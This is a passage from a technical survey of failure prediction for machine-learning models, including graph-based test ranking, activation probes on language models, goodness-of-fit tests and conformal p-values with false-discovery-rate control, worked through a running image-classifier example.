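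3. Build a graph that links each image to the 100 labelled images with the most similar features. More similar images get stronger links.
4. Train a graph neural network to predict which of the labelled images are failures. For each image, keep the output of its second-to-last layer as a summary of the neighbourhood.
5. Train a small network on the labelled images to predict failure from the logits and this summary together.
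6. Rank the unlabelled images by their predicted probability of failure.

A layer of the graph network in Step 4 mixes each image's features with those of its neighbours and then transforms the result:

$$H^{l+1} = \sigma\left(\tilde D^{-\frac12}\tilde A\,\tilde D^{-\frac12} H^{l}\,\Theta^{l}\right)$$

Each row of $H^l$ holds the features of one image at layer $l$. The matrix $\tilde A$ contains the strengths of the links between images, including a link from each image to itself, and $\tilde D$ contains each image's total link strength, which is used to keep images with many links from dominating. The network learns the weights $\Theta^l$, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. The known failures are used only in training, to find the weights that best predict failure.

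Step 2 uses separate features because the classifier is being tested, and its own features may be part of the problem. When Li and colleagues used the classifier's features instead, the results were 6 to 16 percentage points worse on the six classifiers they tried.

They score a ranking by dividing the number of failures it finds within a labelling budget by the most any ranking could find within the same budget. In the running example, the 400 worst-fit test images should contain about 120 of the 200 failures, a score of 60%. The table shows this score averaged over budgets smaller than the total number of failures. Each dataset has three classifiers. Classifier A was trained on equal numbers of images per class, while B and C were trained on unequal numbers. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and STL-10 photographs of objects and animals.

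| Images | Classifier | Random order | Gini score | Neighbourhood only | TestRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A | 30% | 67% | 51% | 77% |
| CIFAR-10 | B | 34% | 68% | 59% | 88% |
| CIFAR-10 | C | 34% | 71% | 75% | 86% |
| SVHN | A | 10% | 63% | 44% | 66% |
| SVHN | B | 12% | 64% | 51% | 76% |
| SVHN | C | 23% | 82% | 94% | 95% |
| STL-10 | A | 39% | 70% | 60% | 79% |
| STL-10 | B | 43% | 73% | 72% | 81% |
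| STL-10 | C | 46% | 73% | 80% | 89% |

TestRank came first for all nine classifiers. Distance-based surprise adequacy, which ignores the known failures, did worse than the Gini score on all nine. The neighbourhood summary alone beat the Gini score only for classifier C, but did so on all three datasets. Li and colleagues found that many of C's failures were in two classes with too little training data. A classifier can be confidently wrong about such classes, so its own output is little help in finding these errors, whereas the pattern is clear from the validation failures.

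The gain was smaller when the training classes were balanced. For classifier A, TestRank beat the Gini score by 9, 3 and 9 points. When Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with two lighter network designs, the difference ranged from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 4.6 for classifier A, and from a gain of 8 to 18 for classifier C. So the method works best on a model with a concentrated weakness, which the researchers created themselves in these experiments.

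It is also unclear how much of the gain requires a graph, because none of the five methods that Li and colleagues compared with TestRank uses the labelled successes and failures. A table of validation failure rates by predicted class might have shown much of the same pattern in classifier C.

TestRank had many more failures to learn from than most teams would. Li and colleagues used 8,000 labelled images for CIFAR-10, 10,000 for SVHN and 1,500 for STL-10, and their classifiers were not very accurate. The failure rate among random picks suggests that each set contained about 600 to 2,700 failures. The team in the running example has only 100, and must keep some of them back to test the failure predictor. If it tests on half the validation set, with 50 failures, a measured AUROC of 0.79 has a 95% margin of error of roughly ±0.08.

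### Probes on a language model's activations

A failure predictor for a language model can run before the model writes anything. As the model reads a question, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the activations at the end of the question predict whether the answer will be right.

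Each model first answers a large set of questions with known answers, and its successes and failures become the labels for training a linear probe. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. Logistic regression turns this sum into a probability of success, which can serve directly as a fit statistic. The layer and token position affect how well the probe predicts success, so questions kept back from training are used to choose the best of many combinations. The chosen probe then runs once on the final test questions. For MATH, a set of competition problems, the split is 6,000 questions for training, 1,500 for choosing the probe and 5,000 for testing.

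The probe might be relying only on a question's length or topic to predict failure. To check this, Lugoloobi and colleagues train two simpler predictors on the same questions, one using the number of words and the other using which words occur. The table gives AUROCs for predicting failure, averaged over MATH, GSM8K and the 2025 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition. The Qwen models answer each question once. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI with adjustable reasoning effort, answers each question five times and is scored on its most common answer.

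| Model | Questions answered correctly | Linear probe | Words used | Question length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 72% | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 81% | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 53% | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | 87% | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 91% | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | 92% | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.46 |

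The probe beats both simple predictors in five of the six rows; the exception is Qwen2.5-1.5B, where counting the words in the question works better. On programming problems, the probes for two small coding models reached AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.91. But these models solved only about 15% of the problems, and the words used were also a good predictor, with an AUROC of up to 0.86.

Probes got worse as GPT-OSS-20B reasoned for longer, with the AUROC falling from 0.78 to 0.64. This makes sense if the outcome then depends more on the reasoning itself, which isn't part of the probe's input. However, the 0.64 is shaky because it averages the AUROCs from three datasets. One of these is AIME 2025, where the model got 28 of 30 questions right at high effort, so that AUROC is based on only two failures.

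The decline also appears on a larger set of 2,975 competition questions, where the rank correlation between the probe's prediction and the model's success rate fell from 0.58 at low effort to 0.40 at high effort. At high effort, replacing the linear probe with a small neural network raised the AUROC from 0.64 to 0.76 in the first experiment, but in the second the network's correlation was only 0.11.

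The same competition questions come with a difficulty rating based on how students did. Probes predicted this rating much better than they predicted the model's own success rate, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 against 0.40 to 0.64. But the student rating was a worse guide to which questions GPT-OSS-20B would fail, so a team can't replace its record of the model's failures with a general difficulty rating.

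It is less clear that a probe trained on one kind of question works on another, because Lugoloobi and colleagues did not test transfer between subjects, such as from mathematics to programming. Some of their questions may also not count as held-out data. They split the programming problems by date to avoid questions that a model might have seen in its own training, but the training questions of MATH and GSM8K have been public for years. A model that has memorised some of the answers will fail on those questions less often than on new ones.

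### Testing where the probabilities are wrong

A failure predictor gives every input a score, but some of the variation in those scores will be noise. Goodness-of-fit tests check whether a model's probabilities are wrong by more than chance can explain. *GRASP* (Javanmard and Mehrabi, 2023) provides such a test for any two-class classifier. It uses held-out data to test whether the average gap between the classifier's probabilities and the true ones exceeds a chosen tolerance, and it is valid for any sample size. It gives one result for the whole classifier, so it can't identify which inputs are responsible for the gap.

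To find them, a team can study the residual, which is the outcome minus the predicted probability. In the running example, the outcome is 1 if the classifier was right and 0 if it was wrong, and the predicted probability is its highest class probability. If that probability averages 0.85 over a group of validation images and the classifier gets 70% of them right, the average residual is −0.15. The team can fit a regression that estimates the average residual as a function of the input, test where it differs from zero, and apply the regression to the test images too.

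A ranking by chance of failure should use the classifier's probability plus the estimated residual, which is 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70 for the group above. The residual alone doesn't measure the chance of failure. For example, if the classifier gives a group of images a probability of 0.5 and gets half of them right, the residual is zero but the failure rate is 50%.

#### Models that predict a quantity

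A predicted price or distance isn't simply right or wrong, but some models that predict such quantities give a whole probability distribution, which a team can test. *Diagnostics for Conditional Density Models and Bayesian Inference Algorithms*, by Zhao, Dalmasso and colleagues, starts from the probability integral transform (PIT), the probability that the model gave to values below the true one. If the model gives a 30% chance of a price under $200,000 and the house sells for exactly $200,000, the PIT is 0.3. If the model is correct, PIT values are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

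An even spread over the whole dataset doesn't prove that the model is correct, because errors in different places can cancel out. In Zhao and colleagues' example, two variables $x_1$ and $x_2$ have a correlation of 0.8, and the true answer is their sum plus noise. A model that ignores $x_2$ can only predict $1.8x_1$ on average. At $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 2$, it predicts 1.8 when the true average is 3. For other inputs its prediction is too high by the same amount, so the standard check on 200 held-out cases detected no problem.

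Their own test checks the model separately at each location $x$. For a level $\alpha$, let $r_\alpha(x)$ be the chance that the PIT is below $\alpha$ for inputs at $x$. The model's distribution is correct at $x$ exactly when $r_\alpha(x) = \alpha$ for every $\alpha$.

1. Compute the PIT of every held-out case.
2. For each $\alpha$ in a list $G$ of levels, mark the cases with a PIT below $\alpha$, and train a regression to predict the mark from the input.
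3. At the location of interest, average the squared differences between the regressions' predictions and the levels:

$$T(x) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{\alpha\in G}\left(\hat r_\alpha(x)-\alpha\right)^2$$

4. Replace the PIT values with random numbers between 0 and 1, which is how they would look if the model were correct. Train the regressions again and recompute $T(x)$. Repeat this many times.
5. The p-value is the share of these repetitions with a larger $T(x)$ than the real data gave.

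Averaging $T(x)$ over the held-out cases gives an overall test. In the example above, its p-value was 0.004 for the model that ignores $x_2$ and 0.894 for one that uses both variables. The local tests found no problem near $x_2 = 0.8x_1$, where the errors happen to be small, but found increasingly strong evidence of a problem further from that line.

Zhao and colleagues also tried the method on simulated 20 × 20-pixel images of galaxies. In one experiment, 90% of the galaxies were nearly round and 10% were elongated. The local tests showed that the model fitted the round ones well but not the elongated ones. The direction of the differences between $\hat r_\alpha(x)$ and $\alpha$ also shows the kind of error, such as whether the predictions are too low or the distribution is too narrow.

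#### Failures against successes

The regression idea comes from earlier work on comparing two groups. In *Global and Local Two-Sample Tests via Regression*, Kim, Lee and Lei (2018) trained a regression to predict which group a case belongs to, and tested where the prediction differed from the overall proportion. They used this method to find where galaxies with high and low rates of star formation differ in shape.

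If the two groups are the validation failures and successes, the regression estimates the failure rate at each location, and the test shows where that rate differs from the overall 10%. To get p-values, the team shuffles the labels "failure" and "success" among the validation images, retrains the regression, and repeats this many times. It then has to correct for the number of locations it tested. Kim and colleagues show that the test's ability to detect real differences depends on the regression's error, so a poor regression will miss some of them.

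#### Risk models in medicine

Doctors often use logistic regression to predict a patient's risk of dying from a handful of measurements. With so few inputs, it is possible to draw a map of the misfit. Ebrahim, Hussein and El-Kotory (2026), in *Where Does a Logistic Risk Model Fail?*, choose the two measurements with the strongest effects, rank the patients on each and divide both rankings into six equal parts. This gives a grid of 36 cells. In each cell, they add up the residuals and divide by the standard deviation that the total would have if the model were right:

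$$m = \frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat p_i)}{\sqrt{\sum_i \hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)}}$$

If a cell contains 25 patients with a predicted risk of 10% each and 6 of them die, $m = (6-2.5)/1.5 \approx 2.3$. A small neural network, trained beforehand on simulated maps, turns the 36 values into a single score. To find how high the score would be by chance, the method simulates outcomes from the fitted model, refits the model and redraws the map, 199 times.

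On records of 8,873 seriously ill hospital patients, the test rejected a model in which risk could only rise steadily or fall steadily as each measurement increased. The map showed that this was because both very low and very high blood pressure were dangerous, as were very slow and very fast breathing. A calibration curve, which compares predicted and actual risk among patients with similar predictions, hides this pattern because it mixes patients from the extremes with patients from the middle. When Ebrahim and colleagues fitted the model on part of the data and tested it on the rest, their test rejected it every time, while a standard test based on the calibration curve nearly always passed it. The map can still miss errors that cancel out within a cell and errors that depend on a measurement outside the grid.

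A companion paper, *One Goodness-of-Fit Test Is Not Enough* (Ebrahim, El-Kotory and Hussein, 2026), divides misfit into four parts. The predictions can be too high or too low overall, they can be too extreme or too moderate, or the true risk can be a curved function of the model's score. The fourth part is misfit among patients with the same score. Adjusting the score can repair the first three, but the fourth requires a different model.

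The division is useful for ranking too. Suppose the score is the classifier's highest probability and the outcome is whether its prediction was right. A ranking uses only the order of the scores, so if repairing the first three parts preserves that order, the same images stay at the bottom. Only correcting the misfit among images with the same score can rank one of them above another.

Ebrahim, El-Kotory and Hussein also give an exact reason for using held-out data. Fitting a logistic regression makes the residuals sum to zero on the training data, and does the same for the residuals multiplied by the scores. A check on the training data will therefore always find that the predictions are right on average and neither too extreme nor too moderate, even if they are badly wrong in both respects for new patients. All four parts can show up on held-out data.

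In simulations by Ebrahim and colleagues with 1,000 held-out patients, the new procedure detected three kinds of misfit among patients with similar scores in 96% to 100% of datasets. The Hosmer–Lemeshow test, the usual choice in medicine, groups patients by predicted risk and detected the same misfit in only 46% to 58%. Testing the four parts separately without correcting for the number of tests gave false alarms in 16% to 18% of datasets where the model was right. The correction reduced this to about 5%.

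### From tested groups to unlabelled inputs

These tests use labelled cases, and their results apply to the population those cases come from. An unlabelled test image has no residual to test, so the team can only use the regression to get an estimate based on the outcomes of similar validation images. Zhao and colleagues note that their method gives an answer at any location, even where there are no data. An answer there is an extrapolation, and is only as good as the regression's assumptions about how the misfit varies between locations.

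Massiani, Fiedler and colleagues (2025), in *A Kernel Conditional Two-Sample Test*, make these assumptions explicit. They compare two relationships between inputs and outputs, such as a machine's behaviour before and after a repair, and look for the inputs at which the average outputs differ. No useful test can guarantee its error rate for every possible relationship, because two relationships may differ only where nobody has collected data. They therefore restrict the possibilities, for example to relationships that vary smoothly by a limited amount. They estimate both relationships, put a margin of error around each estimate, and report a difference only where the gap between the estimates exceeds the two margins combined.

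This works as long as the true relationships satisfy the restriction. The theoretical margins also depend on quantities that nobody knows in practice, such as how smooth the relationships are, so Massiani and colleagues estimate the margins by resampling the data. They describe this step as heuristic.

Even in places with data, a small number of failures limits what a team can find. Ebrahim, El-Kotory and Hussein give a formula for the sample size needed to detect an average error of $\delta$ in the predicted probabilities, with an 80% chance of success at the 5% level:

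$$n \ge \frac{7.85\;\overline{p(1-p)}}{\delta^2}$$

The bar denotes an average over the cases. Suppose the classifier in the running example gives every image a 90% chance of being right. With all 1,000 validation images, the team can detect an error of about 2.7 percentage points in the predicted overall failure rate. For a slice with 50 validation images, the smallest detectable error is about 12 points, so the slice's real failure rate would have to be about 22% rather than the expected 10%. A 36-cell map would have about 28 images per cell, with fewer than three expected failures in each. Even if one cell's failure rate doubled, its z-score would typically be about 1.8, and chance alone would probably push one or two of the other cells beyond ±1.96.

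More labels from the same source would help with this, but not with kinds of input that the source doesn't contain. If the validation set has no night photographs, a failure predictor will treat each night photograph in the test set like the daytime images it most resembles. Li and colleagues acknowledge that TestRank assumes the labelled images cover the range of the test images. If there is a gap, they recommend examining the test images and filling it before ranking anything. A team can look for such gaps by measuring how far each test image is from its nearest validation images. For test images with no close neighbours, the estimated failure rate is mostly guesswork, and a few new labels would be more informative.

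## What does a place in the ranking say about one input?

A fit value means little without something to compare it with. A highest class probability of 0.62 may be unusually low for one classifier and quite ordinary for another. The conformal p-value turns the fit of a test input into a rank among the validation inputs. If $s$ is the fit of the test input and $s_1,\dots,s_n$ are the fits of the validation inputs,

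$$p = \frac{1+\#\{i : s_i \le s\}}{n+1}$$

Suppose 9 of the 1,000 validation images in the running example fit at least as badly as a given test image. That test image has a p-value of 10/1,001, or about 0.01.

A p-value is valid if the chance of getting $t$ or less is at most $t$. This holds whenever the test image is exchangeable with the validation images. To see why, put all $n+1$ images together and rank them by fit. Exchangeability makes the test image equally likely to have any of the $n+1$ ranks. Its p-value is its rank divided by $n+1$, so if no two images have the same fit,

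$$P(p\le t)=\frac{\lfloor t(n+1)\rfloor}{n+1}\le t,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. Ties can only raise the p-value, so the inequality still holds. The 1 in the numerator counts the test image itself. Without it, any image that fits worse than every validation image would have a p-value of zero, even with a validation set of ten.

The argument uses only the order of the fits, so it works for any statistic. A team could rank its images by random numbers and still get valid p-values, but failures would be no more likely than successes to have low ones. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (Song, Jin and Candès, 2026) uses a stronger result. If all the test inputs are exchangeable with the validation inputs, the joint distribution of their p-values depends only on the number of validation inputs and the number of test inputs, so anyone can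 simulate it.

The statistic has to treat validation and test images alike, so if a failure predictor is trained on some of the validation images, its p-values have to be computed from the others.

### Unusual inputs and wrong answers

A p-value here can test either of two hypotheses, which are easy to confuse. The same-source hypothesis is that the test image comes from the same distribution as the validation images. To test it, the team compares the test image with all 1,000 validation images. The success hypothesis is that the classifier is right on the test image. To test this one, the team compares the test image only with the 900 validation images that the classifier got right, so the divisor in the formula is 901.

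*Revamping Conformal Selection With Optimal Power* (Qin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) rewrites a hypothesis about an unseen outcome as one about which distribution the input comes from. This makes the difference between the same-source and success hypotheses clearer. Let $g_0$ be the distribution of images that the classifier gets right and $g_1$ the distribution of those it gets wrong. The validation images come from a mixture of the two, $g = 0.9\,g_0 + 0.1\,g_1$. Under the same-source hypothesis the test image comes from $g$, and under the success hypothesis it comes from $g_0$.

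Inputs that the classifier gets wrong are part of $g$. If the 2,000 test images are exchangeable with the validation images, the same-source hypothesis is true for all of them, including the 200 or so that the classifier gets wrong, so rejecting it for any of them is a mistake. When the hypothesis is false, for example because a photograph comes from a new kind of camera, the classifier may still be right. Rejecting the hypothesis is evidence that an input is unusual, but showing that the model fails on it takes further evidence.

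The best statistic for finding failures is the ratio of the two densities, because the Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that this ratio gives the most powerful test of $g_0$ against $g_1$. Qin and colleagues show that ranking by this ratio is the same as ranking by the probability of the wanted outcome, which here is failure. Ranking by distance from known inputs may be better for detecting new cameras but still worse for detecting failures.

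A low p-value for the success hypothesis does not give the probability of failure. A p-value of 0.01 means that about 1% of successes fit at least this badly. The share of images with such p-values that are failures also depends on how common failures are and how many of them fit this badly. In the running example, the worst-fit fifth contains 140 of the 900 validation successes, so the p-values there go up to 141/901, or about 0.16. Yet an image from this fifth still has a 70% chance of being a success.

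### Testing 2,000 images at once

If 2,000 test images are exchangeable with the 1,000 validation images, about 20 of them will have a same-source p-value of 0.01 or less by chance. The worst-fitting of all 3,000 images has a two in three chance of being a test image, because two thirds of the images are test images. When it is a test image, it gets the lowest possible p-value, 1/1,001. So a team that picks out its most extreme test image will usually find this p-value even when nothing is unusual about the test set.

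The usual remedy is to control the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of flagged inputs that the team flagged wrongly, which counts as zero if it flags none. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does this for $m$ test inputs and a chosen rate $\alpha$:

1. Sort the p-values from lowest to highest.
2. Find the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $\alpha k/m$.
3. Flag the $k$ inputs with the lowest p-values, or none if there is no such $k$.

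If the classifier were right on all $m$ images, about $mt$ of them would have p-values of $t$ or less. If $k$ images have p-values that low, $mt/k$ estimates the share of them that are false alarms. This estimate tends to be too high because some of the $m$ images are failures. The procedure produces the longest list for which the estimate is at most $\alpha$.

A small validation set can leave the list empty. No p-value for the success hypothesis can be below 1/901, so, as Deng and Fu (2026) note in *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets*, any non-empty list must contain at least $m/(\alpha(n+1))$ inputs. For the running example at a 10% FDR, this is $2{,}000/(0.1\times 901) = 22.2$, so the list needs at least 23 images. If the list extends further up the ranking, to images that a few validation successes fit as badly as, it must be longer still.

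| Validation successes at or below the cut-off | p-value at the cut-off | Test images needed at 10% FDR | Test images needed at 50% FDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0011 | 23 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.0022 | 45 | 9 |
| 4 | 0.0055 | 111 | 23 |
| 9 | 0.0111 | 222 | 45 |
| 140 | 0.1565 | 3,130 | 626 |

The team can therefore flag 23 images if they all fit worse than every validation success, or 45 images if one validation success fits as badly as some of them. Both conditions are hard to meet. On average, about 2 of the roughly 1,800 test successes will fit worse than all 900 validation successes, so a list of 23 needs about 21 failures that also fit that badly, which is more than a tenth of all the failures in the test set. The fourth row would need all of the roughly 200 failures.

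The team can check in advance whether this is realistic by counting how many of its 100 validation failures fit worse than every validation success. If only two or three do, a 10% FDR will probably produce an empty list. The last row shows that the worst-fit fifth of the test images (400 images) contains too many successes to meet even a 50% FDR.

Randomising the p-values removes their lower limit. An image that fits worse than every validation success gets a random value between 0 and 1/901 instead of exactly 1/901. Deng and Fu prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still controls the FDR if each image has its own independent random draw. But if the team assigns the smallest draws to the worst-fit images, even a single p-value can become invalid. If just one test image fits worse than all the validation successes, and no list of two or more images qualifies, the random draw gives that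 image only about a 4.5% chance of making the list. Deng and Fu conclude that randomisation can produce extra discoveries but doesn't generally replace a larger validation set.

### Many p-values from one validation set

The 2,000 p-values are not independent, because the team computes all of them from the same validation images. If those images happen to fit unusually well, every test image looks worse by comparison, and all the p-values are too low. In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022) worked out how much this dependence matters for different procedures.

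It ruins Fisher's combination test, a standard way of pooling p-values to test a whole batch. Here it would test whether all 2,000 images come from the validation distribution. The test computes $-2\sum_j \ln p_j$ and rejects the hypothesis if the total is higher than independent p-values would produce 5% of the time. Bates and colleagues show that the correlation between the terms for any two exchangeable test inputs is $1/(n+2)$, which is only about 0.001 for 1,000 validation images. But 2,000 test images form about two million pairs, and together these correlations triple the variance of the total. For large samples, the real false-alarm rate of a 5% test is

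$$1-\Phi\left(\frac{1.645}{\sqrt{1+m/n}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With twice as many test images as validation images, this is about 17%. With three times as many, it is 20.5%, and it approaches 50% as the test set grows. These are averages over validation sets, and some sets are much worse. In the running example, one validation set in ten would give a false-alarm rate of about 57% or more. The test can be repaired by shifting and rescaling the total, and Bates and colleagues give the formula.

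The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still works because the dependence is positive: if one success has a higher p-value, the other p-values tend to be higher too. Let $R$ be the length of the list. A success $j$ that is on the list adds $1/R$ to the share of false alarms, so its expected contribution to the FDR is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac1k\,P\left(p_j\le\tfrac{\alpha k}{m},\,R=k\right)\;\le\;\frac{\alpha}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}P\left(R=k \;\middle|\; p_j\le\tfrac{\alpha k}{m}\right)$$

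The inequality holds because each p-value is valid on its own. If the condition on the right were the same for every $k$, the probabilities would add up to at most 1. The condition instead loosens as $k$ grows, allowing higher values of $p_j$. With positive dependence, higher values of $p_j$ make short lists more likely, which keeps the sum at or below 1. Each success therefore contributes at most $\alpha/m$. With 1,800 successes among 2,000 images, the FDR at a 10% target is at most 9%.

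This bound is an average over all the validation sets the team might have collected, but the team has only one. Bates and colleagues describe how much the false-alarm rate varies between validation sets. For a same-source cut-off of 0.01 and 1,000 validation images, the rate averages 1% but exceeds 1.5% for about 7% of validation sets. The number of test images that fall below the cut-off by chance still averages 20, but its standard deviation is about 8 instead of the 4 that independent p-values would give.

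They also offer adjusted p-values that are valid for, say, 90% of validation sets, but these are considerably more conservative. With 900 validation successes, one of their adjustments raises the lowest possible p-value from 0.0011 to 0.0051 and lengthens the shortest possible list at a 10% FDR from 23 images to 103.

Song and colleagues point out that the share of false alarms in one particular list can be well above the FDR, and that the guarantee fails if the team changes its target after seeing the results, for instance by raising it from 5% to 10% because the list was too short. They instead compute an upper limit on the share of false alarms that holds at every cut-off at once with a chosen probability, such as 90%. To find it, they simulate p-values many times from their known joint distribution and record how many fall below each cut-off. A team can then look at the whole ranking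 before deciding where to stop.

### Conformal selection

*Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (Jin and Candès, 2022) develops conformal selection, a method for listing inputs whose unseen outcomes are probably of a chosen kind, such as drug molecules that are probably active. If the chosen outcome is a model failure, the method lists probable failures and limits the expected share of false alarms in that list.

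Their recommended score is $V(x,y) = My - \hat\mu(x)$, where $y$ is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, $\hat\mu(x)$ is a prediction of failure and $M$ is a large constant. The team can use the negative of the fit as $\hat\mu$. A success's score is then its fit, and a validation failure's score is its fit plus $M$, which puts it above every success. The team doesn't know $y$ for a test image, so it scores the image as if it were a success. It then counts the validation images with lower scores, adds 1, divides by $n+1$ and applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure.

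Only validation successes can have lower scores than a test image, so the count is the same as for the success hypothesis. The divisor is now 1,001 instead of 901, which makes the p-values about 10% lower and reduces the shortest possible list at a 10% FDR from 23 images to 20. Jin and Candès can justify the larger divisor because they control the chance that an image both is a success and has a low p-value. Since 10% of the images are failures, that chance is smaller than the chance of a low p-value among successes alone.

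In the worst-fit fifth of the test images, the estimated share of false alarms is $2{,}000\times\frac{141}{901}/400 = 78\%$ with the divisor 901 and 70% with 1,001. The expected share of successes in that fifth is also 70%. But the lower estimate requires both successes and failures to follow the same distribution in the validation and test sets. The divisor 901 requires this only of the successes, so a team that expects new kinds of failure has a reason to use it and accept slightly shorter lists.

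Jin and Candès tested the method on 41,127 molecules, about 3% of them active against HIV. They trained a small neural network on 60% of the molecules and used 20% as validation data and the remaining 20%, about 8,000 molecules, as test data. They averaged the results over 100 random splits.

| Target FDR | Actual share of false alarms | Active molecules found | Length of list |
|---|---|---|---|
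| 10% | 9.6% | 8% | 26.5 |
| 20% | 19.6% | 17% | 64 |
| 50% | 49.5% | 41% | 240 |

The actual rates are very close to the targets, but a short list of reliable finds leaves out most of the active molecules. A more obvious method, which selected every molecule whose 90% prediction set contained only the label "active", did far worse on false alarms, since about 80% of the molecules it selected were inactive. The prediction sets contained the true label 90% of the time on average over all molecules, but the selected molecules were a small and unrepresentative group.

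If no part of the ranking has at least 90% failures, no procedure can reliably reach a 10% FDR. Jin and Candès note that an empty list may then be the only way to meet the target. This is probably common with classifiers that are usually right, such as Gogulapati's, which was right on most of even its 1,000 worst-fit images. A 50% target may be more useful for a team that only wants to know where to look, since a person will inspect the images anyway. The team should choose the target before seeing the list.

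### What an average leaves out

All these guarantees are averages over inputs, so the false alarms may fall mostly on one group. Suppose 50 of the 900 validation successes are night photographs, which tend to have a low fit. A cut-off at the lowest 5% of successes flags 45 images. If 30 of these are night photographs, the false-alarm rate is 60% for that group and under 2% for the other images. The p-values are still valid, because the average rate is 5%.

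Localised conformal p-values try to compare each input with similar ones. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Testing based on Localized Conformal p-values*, replace the count of validation cases with a weighted sum, in which nearby cases have more weight. With high values meaning good fit, their p-value for a test input $x$ is

$$p_L=\frac{\sum_i H(x_i,\tilde x)\,\mathbf 1\{s_i\le s\}+\xi\,H(x,\tilde x)}{\sum_i H(x_i,\tilde x)+H(x,\tilde x)}$$

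The weight $H$ falls with distance at a rate that depends on a bandwidth $h$, and $\xi$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The weights are centred on $\tilde x$, a random point near $x$, instead of on $x$. Centring the weights there makes the p-value exactly valid on average. As the bandwidth shrinks, the p-value also becomes approximately valid within any fixed group of inputs, such as night photographs.

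Localising leaves fewer cases to compare with. If only the 50 night-time successes count as near, a night photograph that fits worse than all of them gets a random p-value between 0 and 1/51. Most such values are far too high to remain significant after a correction for 2,000 tests. The problem is worse when the team measures similarity with many features. The effective number of neighbours is proportional to $nh^d$ for $d$ features and bandwidth $h$, so with ten features, halving the bandwidth divides it by about 1,000. The weights also complicate the dependence between p-values, and Wu and colleagues add a further calibration step to the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to control the FDR for outliers.

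Jin and Ren (2024), in *Confidence on the Focal*, point out that a test input chosen for its rank is no longer exchangeable with the whole validation set. They compare it only with the validation cases that the team would have chosen in its place. For an image from the worst-fit 400 of the 2,000 test images, these are roughly the worst-fit 200 of the 1,000 validation images. The relevant failure rate is therefore the 30% from that row of the running example's table, not the overall 10%. Jin and Ren give exact methods for this and for more complicated selection rules, provided the rule doesn't depend on the order of the validation cases.

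### When the test inputs come from somewhere else

A distribution shift can change what a rank among validation inputs means. Suppose a new camera takes slightly blurred photographs, so that 5% of the new successes fit as badly as the worst 1% of validation successes. Among 1,800 test successes, about 90 will then have p-values of 0.01 or less, instead of 18. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure will treat the extra 72 small p-values as evidence of failure. A shift towards better fit hides failures by raising their p-values.

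If 100 test images have same-source p-values of 0.01 or less when chance would produce about 20, the two sets are probably not exchangeable, and the team shouldn't trust its p-values for the success hypothesis. This check only detects changes that affect the fit, so it will miss new images on which the classifier is wrong but just as confident as before.

Localised p-values can deal with one kind of shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but similar inputs still behave the same way. Wu and colleagues prove that the error in the p-values is then small if the change in the mix is gradual compared with the bandwidth. A moderate increase in the share of night photographs would probably be manageable if the validation set contains enough of them.

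*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how such guarantees hold up on new tasks for models that control a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. At each step, a small network computes a failure score from the model's internal activations, and the system raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The researchers wanted to limit the share of successful attempts that cause an alarm and guarantee that a minimum share of failures cause one before anything goes wrong.

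Their method, Learn then Test, checks candidate thresholds on labelled attempts that the small network didn't train on, and certifies those for which both targets hold with 90% confidence. If no threshold qualifies, it abstains. It doesn't use conformal p-values. The main experiment had 14 runs on simulated tasks, with several limits on false alarms. In each run, the researchers kept some tasks out of both training and calibration.

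On new attempts at tasks seen in training, both targets held in every certified run. On unseen tasks, the false-alarm target held in 40% to 86% of certified runs, depending on the false-alarm limit, and the early-detection target held in 57% to 90%. The results on unseen tasks had no guarantee, because those attempts are not exchangeable with the calibration attempts. Podolinsky and colleagues describe the figures as trends. For false-alarm limits from 15% to 50%, the method abstained on 4 to 7 of the 14 runs. That left 7 to 10 certified runs, so each one changes the percentages by 10 to 14 points.

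A more common calibration method, which only limits false alarms, met its target in at most 21% of runs on unseen tasks. It never abstains, so this figure covers all 14 runs, including those that Learn then Test did not certify. Part of the gap between the two methods may come from the hard runs being left out of the Learn then Test figure.

Having both targets also gives a lower limit on the chance that an alarm is real. If a share $\pi$ of attempts fail, at least a share $\beta$ of failures cause an alarm, and at most a share $\alpha$ of successes do,

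$$P(\text{failure}\mid\text{alarm}) \ge \frac{\pi\beta}{\pi\beta+(1-\pi)\alpha}$$

In the running example, treating the worst-fit fifth of inputs as alarms makes $\pi = 0.1$, $\beta = 0.6$ and $\alpha = 0.156$, and the formula gives 30%, as before. In the robot experiments, the limit was between 58% and 71%. It held in every certified run on seen tasks and in 70% to 100% of certified runs on unseen tasks.

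Abstaining protects a team from a detector that is too weak to meet the targets, but it doesn't show when a task is unfamiliar, because all the calibration attempts come from tasks the detector has already seen.

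## How many real failures do the rankings find?

Conformal methods limit false alarms for any fit statistic, even a useless one, so they don't show which statistic finds the most failures. To compare statistics, researchers take a labelled test set, rank its inputs with each statistic without using the labels, and then use the labels to count how many failures are near the bottom of each ranking.

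### Failures or outliers?

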